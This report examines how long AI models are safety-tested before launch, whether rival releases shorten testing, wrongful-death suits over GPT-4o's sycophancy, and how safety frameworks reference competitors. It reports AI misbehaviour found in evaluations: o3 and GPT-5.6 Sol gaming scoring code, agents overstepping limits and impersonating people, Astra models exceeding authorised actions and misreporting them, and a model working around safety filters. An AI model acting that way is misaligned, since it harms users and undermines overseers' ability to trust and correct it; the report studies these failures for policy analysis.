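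The judge still has basic legal questions to settle. One, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), is whether a chatbot is a product, since OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service" and product liability law does not cover services. A ruling for OpenAI on that point would remove the claims of defective design, but the plaintiffs have also sued for negligence, where a deliberate decision to skimp on tests would matter more. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April 2026 a federal judge ruled only that a separate suit over a murder-suicide could go ahead alongside the state case.

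*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covered 13 more complaints from a single week of October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They can pursue that charge without proving why OpenAI chose its launch date.

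Neither testimony about the choice of 13 May nor a trial date for the grouped cases appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest testimony came from Musk's suit against OpenAI. Carrier's lawyers cite Helen Toner, a former board member, who testified that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board, and Murati, who testified that Altman lied to her about a model's safety review. Both would help a plaintiff to argue that Altman had a habit of going around safety checks. But GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, six months before GPT-4o, and the lawyers cite neither witness on Google's conference. The jury decided on 18 May 2026, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), so it did not need to weigh their testimony.

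OpenAI's public replies have focused on what caused the deaths. In the Raine case, it denied responsibility and blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In the case of a woman with epilepsy who died after reducing her medication, a spokesperson called the events heartbreaking and said she had used a model OpenAI had since discontinued. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

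Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could resolve the question of the launch date. OpenAI's launch schedule from before mid-March 2024 would show whether it ever planned a later launch, and April messages between Altman, Murati and the preparedness team would probably show why they thought the launch could not be moved from May. A settlement could keep these documents private.

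### Would longer tests have caught the flattery?

Even if the plaintiffs are right about the date and the months of lost tests, they would still have to connect those tests to the behaviour they say caused harm. The suits concern a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, known as sycophancy, and to keep distressed people talking. The shortened week of testing instead checked whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, which OpenAI's framework defined as an event that causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm or death to many people.

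Another two months of trying to get GPT-4o to plan a cyberattack would have taught OpenAI almost nothing about how it responds to a lonely teenager. The persuasion tests were the most relevant, but they measured whether the model could change people's political opinions. A sycophantic model does nearly the reverse by affirming the opinions people already hold.

Tests for self-harm content are more relevant. The Raines' lawyers compare two GPT-4o scores from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent a single request, but 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

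The testing seems to have been limited more by the choice of test than by the time available. More time spent on single prompts would only have confirmed the perfect score more precisely, while testing longer conversations would have found the weakness quickly. If GPT-4o failed 26.5% of longer conversations in May 2024, a tester who tried 20 of them, which takes an afternoon, had a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure. The real rate in May 2024 is unknown because OpenAI updated the model several times before it published the comparison.

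The plaintiffs can reasonably answer that staff rushing through a fixed list of tests don't stop to ask what the list has missed. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about outside evaluators who have only a few weeks. But OpenAI had nearly a year after the launch to add a test for sycophancy and did not. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In its public review on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for sycophancy, and that it had released the update although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

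### What changed after the launch

The people in these cases used a model that OpenAI kept changing, and their own lawyers disagree about when it became dangerous.

| Person | Date of the harm | Time since launch | When ChatGPT's answers changed, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | March 2025 | 10 months | Around the updates of November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | 11 months | At the launch, and again after new rules in February 2025 |
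| Sam Nelson | May 2025 | 12 months | At the launch |
| Alice Carrier | July 2025 | 13 months | After updates from November 2024 onwards |

Nelson's case most clearly supports blaming the launch. He died of an accidental overdose at 19. His parents' complaint includes a screenshot from 9 April 2024 in which ChatGPT refuses to answer questions about recreational drugs, according to PPC Land. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reported that ChatGPT gave him information about doses and combinations after GPT-4o replaced the older model. If that is accurate, the change came with the new model, and comparing the two models on the same drug questions could have revealed it before 13 May.

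Carrier's lawyers, by contrast, write that ChatGPT "continued to reply appropriately" to Alice through 2024, although GPT-4o had been her default model since May. They attribute the trouble to later updates, which made the model's answers more personal and more emotional. A longer testing window before the launch could not have caught faults that OpenAI introduced six to 14 months later. The relevant tests for Alice were those OpenAI ran, or didn't run, before each update, and no rival's conference explains how OpenAI handled them.

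Lines attempted suicide in March 2025 and Raine died on 11 April, both before the notorious update came out later that month. Earlier versions must therefore have been capable of the behaviour described in their complaints.

Raine's lawyers put much of the blame on OpenAI's written policies. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, the company published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It instructed the chatbot to give people who raised mental health problems a space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care, but still instructed the model never to encourage or enable it.

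The lawyers argue that the rush to launch left no time to find contradictions in these rules. That may be partly true of the May version, but OpenAI said when it published the document that it had not yet trained models on that form of it, so the text may have had little effect on the GPT-4o that launched five days later. The February version came out nine months after I/O, when there was no such deadline. Both versions seem to reflect deliberate choices about how a chatbot should treat someone in distress, and some clinicians would defend not ending the conversation. More testing might have shown OpenAI that this worked badly in practice, but only if the tests covered long conversations with vulnerable people. A launch in the autumn of 2024, after months of extra work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, could have led to the same updates and rules.

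## How long models were tested before launch

OpenAI's staff spent one week on GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests. Developers publish long reports on what their tests found but seldom say how long the tests took, so most of what outsiders know about testing times comes from leaks and from evaluators who received a model early.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, launched it in March 2023 and said it had spent six months making the model safer. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its testers days. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given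 to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also described a cut from months to days.

The comparison probably exaggerates the drop. OpenAI's six months covered testing GPT-4, training it to behave better and testing it again. The testers in 2025 were describing only their own time with a model, and may not have known how long colleagues had spent on earlier versions. A former employee told Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

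Still, companies could hardly have kept testing each model for six months at the pace they were launching them. A company that launches about one model a month, as OpenAI did in 2026, and tests each for six months has about six models in testing at any time.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. When Obsolete asked about the newspaper's story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out which results would block a launch, so it can't show whether testers had enough time to obtain them.

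Five days after the story appeared, OpenAI launched o3, the model that some of the newspaper's sources had been testing. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, METR's evaluation "spanned 15 days". This need not contradict the story, because METR worked on earlier checkpoints, while OpenAI also gave outside assessors the versions it was considering for launch. One tester could count 15 days from an early checkpoint, while another could count less than a week from the final version.

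### What outside evaluators received

During 2025, METR got more time to test OpenAI's models before launch. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February. It then had 15 days with o3, and wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and expected more effort to draw out better performance. With GPT-5, it had 28 days between the first checkpoint and the launch. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August. That was about three weeks after METR received the first checkpoint, and it left OpenAI six days to act on the findings before launch.

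Anthropic's evaluators had less time that year. Charnock and colleagues report one week of access each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week.

During its 15 days with o3, METR found that the model sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work. In a task that required speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 did this in five of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. But METR could not rule out that o3 was deliberately hiding abilities, because checking for that would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning.

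METR had access to more information when it tested GPT-5. An AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead, which increased METR's confidence in them. This information may have mattered more than the 13 extra days, but a comparison based only on the number of days doesn't account for it.

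### Models released in 2026

Evaluators' reports from 2026 give more detail about the kind of access they had to models than about how long they had it. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, but gives no start date. METR published the report on 26 June, 13 days before the general launch on 9 July, so OpenAI had at least that long to respond to it. OpenAI described its own testing of GPT-5.6, which combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated tests, as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". "Extensive" could refer to the number of days, staff or automated attacks.

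A longer window might not have rescued METR's main measurement. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considered none of these figures robust. A better figure would require tasks that Sol couldn't cheat on, and no evaluator has time to write those just before a launch. METR also wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

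The introductory sections on testing in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identify the versions that staff and outsiders evaluated, mostly the final ones, but not the dates. The model's training data extends to June 2026 and Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so at most 92 days were available for the rest of the training and all tests of the near-final model.

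The card reports that in a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without refusals scored high enough to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. An experiment with human participants might have settled the matter but would have taken weeks to organise. Anthropic launched without one, and the card doesn't show whether the company would have run one with more time.

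OpenAI's announcements show that the last red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra ended between 1 and 3 September, but not when it began. The several weeks of delays before the launch show only that safety work took longer than OpenAI had planned.

METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, according to the list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR must have had access before that day, but the list doesn't show for how long.

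The UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the institute's judgement that the model of that name could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access to them. Anthropic later declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

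Security concerns or the White House's temporary restriction on British testing could explain the refusal. Haste is not the likeliest reason, even though Google launched a model the next day. A few weeks earlier, as Ticong recounts, the institute had seen AI agents overstep their limits 19 times in 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those cases. In one, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and posed as other people to win over its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls.

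### The recorded windows

In the table of these figures, a dash means only that a figure is missing. The last column gives a nearby launch or conference by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A broader list of models might include a launch a day or two closer.

| Model and launch date | Developer's own tests | Outside evaluators' access | Source for the length | Nearby rival launch or event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
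| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | six months, including repairs | – | OpenAI | Claude, same day |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | one week, catastrophic risks only | about ten weeks for red-teamers | staff; OpenAI | Google's I/O, next day |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | – | one week | METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 days before |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | – | 15 days for METR; under a week for some testers | OpenAI; Financial Times | Gemini 2.5 Flash, next day |
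| Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | – | one week | Charnock and colleagues | Google's I/O, 2 days before |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | – | 28 days | miclchen | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 days before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | – | one week; less for two evaluators | Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's DevDay, 7 days after |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | – | METR, length unknown | – | Muse Spark 1.1, same day |
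| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | under 92 days | METR, length unknown; UK institute, none for Mythos | Anthropic; Ticong | Gemini 3.8 Flash, next day |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | – | – | – | Gemini 3.8 Flash, previous day |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | – | METR, length unknown | – | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, same day |

### Why a window can be short without haste

Automation can shorten a testing window without removing any tests. If a person can grade 200 answers a day, grading a model's answers to 2,000 harmful requests takes ten days by hand and perhaps an hour with another model as the grader. OpenAI's o3 card describes this kind of automatic grading for its tests of disallowed content. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less when someone has to decide what an odd result means, as METR did with Sol's cheating, and it can't speed up an experiment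 in which people attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help.

Work on earlier versions can also make the final testing window look short. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 before the launch while the company monitored the model's behavior. The monitors caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. This use was a form of testing that a list of evaluators' access dates would omit.

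Small upgrades need less new testing if the developer has already examined a similar model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed a few weeks earlier. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might need only basic access when a developer makes a minor update.

A company has less reason to rely on its tests of the previous model when models are close to a danger threshold, because a small improvement could cross it. Anthropic distinguishes between models that could help make a known chemical or biological weapon and those that could help create a new one. It placed Mythos 5 below the second, higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

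### Are windows shorter when a rival is near?

Only five launches in the table's eleven rows have comparable testing periods. Outside evaluators had one week each with GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5; 15 days with o3; and 28 days with GPT-5. The six months for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o are internal figures that cover different work.

The five models don't support the idea that a rival launch close in time shortens the testing window. GPT-5 and o3 had the longest windows, and both launched within two days of a rival's model. Sonnet 4.5 had a week, although its nearest listed event was seven days away. The internal figures don't support the idea either, since GPT-4 had the longest window on record and launched on the same day as Claude.

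Five launches are too few to show the pattern convincingly, even if it exists. Three of the testing windows are identical, so the five can be matched to the launches in only 20 different ways. In the strongest possible result, the launch farthest from a rival would have the longest window and the next farthest would have the next longest. Chance alone would produce that arrangement one time in 20, which only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

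Answering this properly would take far more data. The five testing windows have a standard deviation of about nine days. If rivalry typically shortened evaluators' testing time by five days, a researcher would need more than 50 launches near a rival's and as many that weren't to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the 2026 pace of about one launch a week, collecting that many would take about two years, even if the companies published every window and half the launches fell near a rival's.

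Even with more data, launches would differ in other ways that complicate the comparison. All the testing windows longer than a week were for METR's tests of OpenAI models, so the table partly compares two companies' habits. A major model such as GPT-5 also deserves longer testing, and its importance may attract rival launches. A long window might even cause a launch close to a rival's, since more outsiders know about the model for longer and the date has more time to leak.

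The rival launch closest in date may also be the wrong one to use when measuring competitive pressure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash the day after o3, too late to affect o3's tests unless OpenAI knew it was coming. The more obvious pressure came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 22 days before o3. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*, noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten OpenAI's o3-mini on numerous benchmarks and described o3 as an attempt to retake the lead. A company may hurry for a month to catch up with a rival and still launch on a day when no rival announces anything.

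### System cards that came late

The delay between a model's launch and the publication of its system card is much easier to measure than the length of testing, because outsiders can see both dates. But a late card shows only that the company launched before it had finished writing the card, and it may have finished testing long before launch.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was "experimental", meant to gather feedback, and that the card would come with general availability. It also said it had already tested the model for safety. The explanation would be stronger if Google had kept the experiment small, but within a week it opened the model to free users of the Gemini app.

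OpenAI's delays have been similar or longer. It published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after the model's launch, and the card for deep research, its report-writing tool, 23 days after launch. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Its card for o3 came out on launch day, but eight days later OpenAI added a section on tests of the model's reasoning.

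Anthropic also published part of its safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 five days after launch. The model launched on 5 February, and the list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that a separate report on sabotage risk followed on 10 February. If Anthropic had finished the analysis before launch, the delay only kept outsiders from checking it for five days. If not, Anthropic launched the model without a complete assessment.

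Evaluators' reports now appear closer to launch. METR's list dates its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to October 2024, more than four months after launch, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 39 days after launch. Its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on launch day. Launch-day reports reach customers and journalists when they are most interested, but METR has to stop testing early enough to write them, and the developer's lawyers may have to read them first. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

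### Minimum windows and published windows

Of the five comparable testing windows, only GPT-5's meets the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate. It ran from 10 July to 6 August 2025, the day before the launch, which is exactly 20 working days. METR had used 17 of them by the day it sent its interim report.

Charnock and colleagues argue that longer access would let evaluators repeat runs often enough to get reliable statistics. They assume that staffing stays the same, so more days mean more expert hours. If an evaluator has three people and two other models to test that month, 20 days of access may produce only a week of work.

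Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time, because employees have to supervise it and answer questions. If a company waits for its evaluators before launching, going from one week of access to four also delays the release by three weeks (15 working days). By The Decoder's count, the typical leader on Epoch AI's index kept its place for about seven weeks, so that delay could take up almost half of a company's time in the lead. The delay would be shorter if outside evaluators worked at the same time as the company's own testers, and it might disappear if the company's tests took four weeks anyway.

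If a rule set only a minimum number of days for testing, a company could comply by giving evaluators an early checkpoint and then changing the model. A useful rule would also have to specify which version evaluators receive and what they can do with it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of model, instead of having to meet a minimum testing time. Time to build would run from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check would be how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review it had defined in advance. The developer would also publish a rule for what the team must complete before the next major step.

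The proposal uses OpenAI's July 2026 security incident to show why such intervals matter. Engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but OpenAI didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, about two months later, even though it had full access to its own systems.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that companies would manipulate the numbers, for example by counting build time from a late start or by defining the review so narrowly that it ends quickly. They want an independent supervisor to measure both durations eventually, but a company could begin alone. They argue that this would require some administrative work and expose the company to criticism, but wouldn't reveal what a model can do. The build time might still help rivals guess when the next model was due.

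The paper states that neither number establishes safety, because a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent". The rule published in advance would be more useful than either number for judging whether rivalry affected testing. If a company announced that its tests took 12 days, outsiders could not tell whether it had planned 12 or 20. If it had published a list of required tests before it knew about a rival's launch, they could compare that list with the tests it had finished by release.

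## Delays, and rules that refer to rivals' releases

Some AI companies' safety frameworks contain clauses on what happens if a rival releases a dangerous model first. If such a clause relaxes the requirements, a company could respond to a rival's release by launching with weaker safeguards and still be following its own rules.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* about other developers' releases. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, the company can "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". A High model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a Critical one opens new routes. The reasoning is that once a poorly protected model is on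 the market, restricting OpenAI's own model reduces the world's risk less.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which OpenAI announced the clause, lists the same conditions.

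The clause applies only to safeguards, so OpenAI still has to run its automated capability tests on every covered model, whatever its rivals do. The clause would also be hard to use when answering a rival's launch within two days. To confirm the rival's lapse, OpenAI's staff would have to test what the other model can do and try to break its safeguards, and they could hardly finish in that time. They could finish in time for the next model, though, so the clause is more likely to lower the standard over months than to help OpenAI meet a particular launch date.

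The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards be stronger than the rival's is weak, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20% of harmful requests, OpenAI could stop 30% and meet that condition. The condition on overall risk offers the main protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it, and the condition becomes easier to meet as dangerous models multiply and each new one adds less risk.

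Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI announcing it. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI did not separately commit to announcing this, but it promised to publish its reasoning for major launches, so outsiders might find a rival's influence in a system card.

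OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. It would have to say so publicly, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't. In its September account of Astra, OpenAI argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient in themselves and did not cite any rival's weaker safeguards.

In 2025 OpenAI already expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical using the 2025 definition, so the model seems to have arrived before the update.

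### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's earlier rules did not make safeguards depend on rivals in the same way. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to temporarily stop training more powerful models if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the rules, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

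Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by describing a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

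An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a commitment.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
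| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix doesn't cover the case most like the market in 2026, in which several companies are close together and some take fewer precautions than others. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case. If Anthropic were holding a model back because it was ahead, a rival's launch of an equally good model could even help to end the delay, since it would be a reason to think the lead had gone.

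The first two commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any of its models meets this definition, so neither commitment seems to have delayed a launch.

Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain what the world gains if it continues. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a risk report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

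These reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model. When Anthropic launches a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it has to discuss the difference in a system card or elsewhere.

Later versions kept the commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in July 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. On its page of changes, Anthropic (2026) described this as clarifying a freedom it had always had. That is accurate, but outsiders have nothing to check when pausing is optional.

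The revisions also specified when a model counts as highly capable. Since April, the overall rate of AI progress has had to double, and doubling researchers' productivity has not been enough. Since July, a model has not met the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Both changes make it harder to argue that the commitments apply.

People disagree about how much version 3.0 took away. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post replied that if the policy was meant to depend on others' behaviour,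 Anthropic could have written that directly, and that the change from an unconditional policy was massive.

The commenter is more convincing about what readers could reasonably expect. A company can rewrite its rules, but it still faces some pressure to explain why. Under the new version, Anthropic could continue in the same circumstances without breaking or rewriting any rules.

The old rules were also flawed because they gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, such a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Deadlines in the rules could also rush testers. Anthropic originally had to repeat its main evaluations every three months. It once finished three days late and said the extra time had improved the results. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

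### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also took other developers into account in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google made its adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since a safeguard at one company does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a new model could be judged less dangerous if a comparable one was already on the market.

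OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when choosing which risks to track, but its biology thresholds avoid this effect. They compare a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release does not change whether OpenAI's model counts as High. Google and Meta may have changed their wording since, and there might be no public record of a launch that relied on either passage.

### OpenAI's hold on Astra, August 2026

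OpenAI delayed Astra for two reasons. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra but led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks while it isolated its research systems from the internet and expanded monitoring. The second was Astra's skill at cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

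OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many workloads were still on hold, and so was the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, had told reporters that teams would wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

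OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. In between, Google released two of its smaller Flash models and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI never published Astra's original launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how late it was. On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI still declined to give reporters a specific time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

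The hold on development and the hold on release also had different effects. OpenAI had intended the large training run for future versions of Astra, so pausing it gave no extra days to those testing the version that launched in September. If the pause affected any launch, it would be a later one. The work on safeguards directly affected the September release, and OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

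Tests can miss problems even when a company delays a release. After the break-in, OpenAI built tests with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on. Both results can be right because the tests measured different behaviour, but a company with only its own results would have been too reassured.

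### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan, without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what users authorised without asking and had failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

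The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* relayed that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. It called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision came a day before DevDay, where OpenAI could have presented the model to many software developers.

The next Astra on record was GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, 50 days after the decision. By then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both passed the existing Astra on some measures. Even so, OpenAI kept to its decision, although it may not have had a fixed version ready any sooner.

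This is the clearest evidence in the period that safety tests can stop a launch in a competitive market. In this case, the safety and sales teams wanted much the same thing, because a business won't keep paying for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The outcome might have been different for a fault that customers would never notice, such as a small increase in the help a model gives to someone making a weapon.

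### Meta's Muse model and Claude Mythos Preview

Meta also delayed a Muse model in 2026, citing safety and security. Without the model's original launch date, outsiders can't measure the delay or list what rivals released during it.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in the spring because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction did not necessarily delay the model's first use. Anthropic also stayed in the competition, since it launched Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone in April. A company with several models can hold back the most dangerous one while selling the others.

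The table sets the four cases side by side, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Model | Stated reason | Length | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | security after the July break-in; possible Critical rating | two weeks for some training; several weeks for parts of the release | two Gemini Flash models, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | 50 days from the decision to GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2; Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon |
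| a Muse model | safety and security | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ability to exploit software flaws | restricted from the start | Muse Spark, GPT-5.5 |

### Other reasons to delay

A company that truthfully cites safety for a delay may also have ordinary reasons to postpone a launch, such as reliability. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. Mint described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and preventing it from doing things without permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Jain on the same trade-off. A team that had not yet found the right balance would have had reason to wait even if no safety rule required it.

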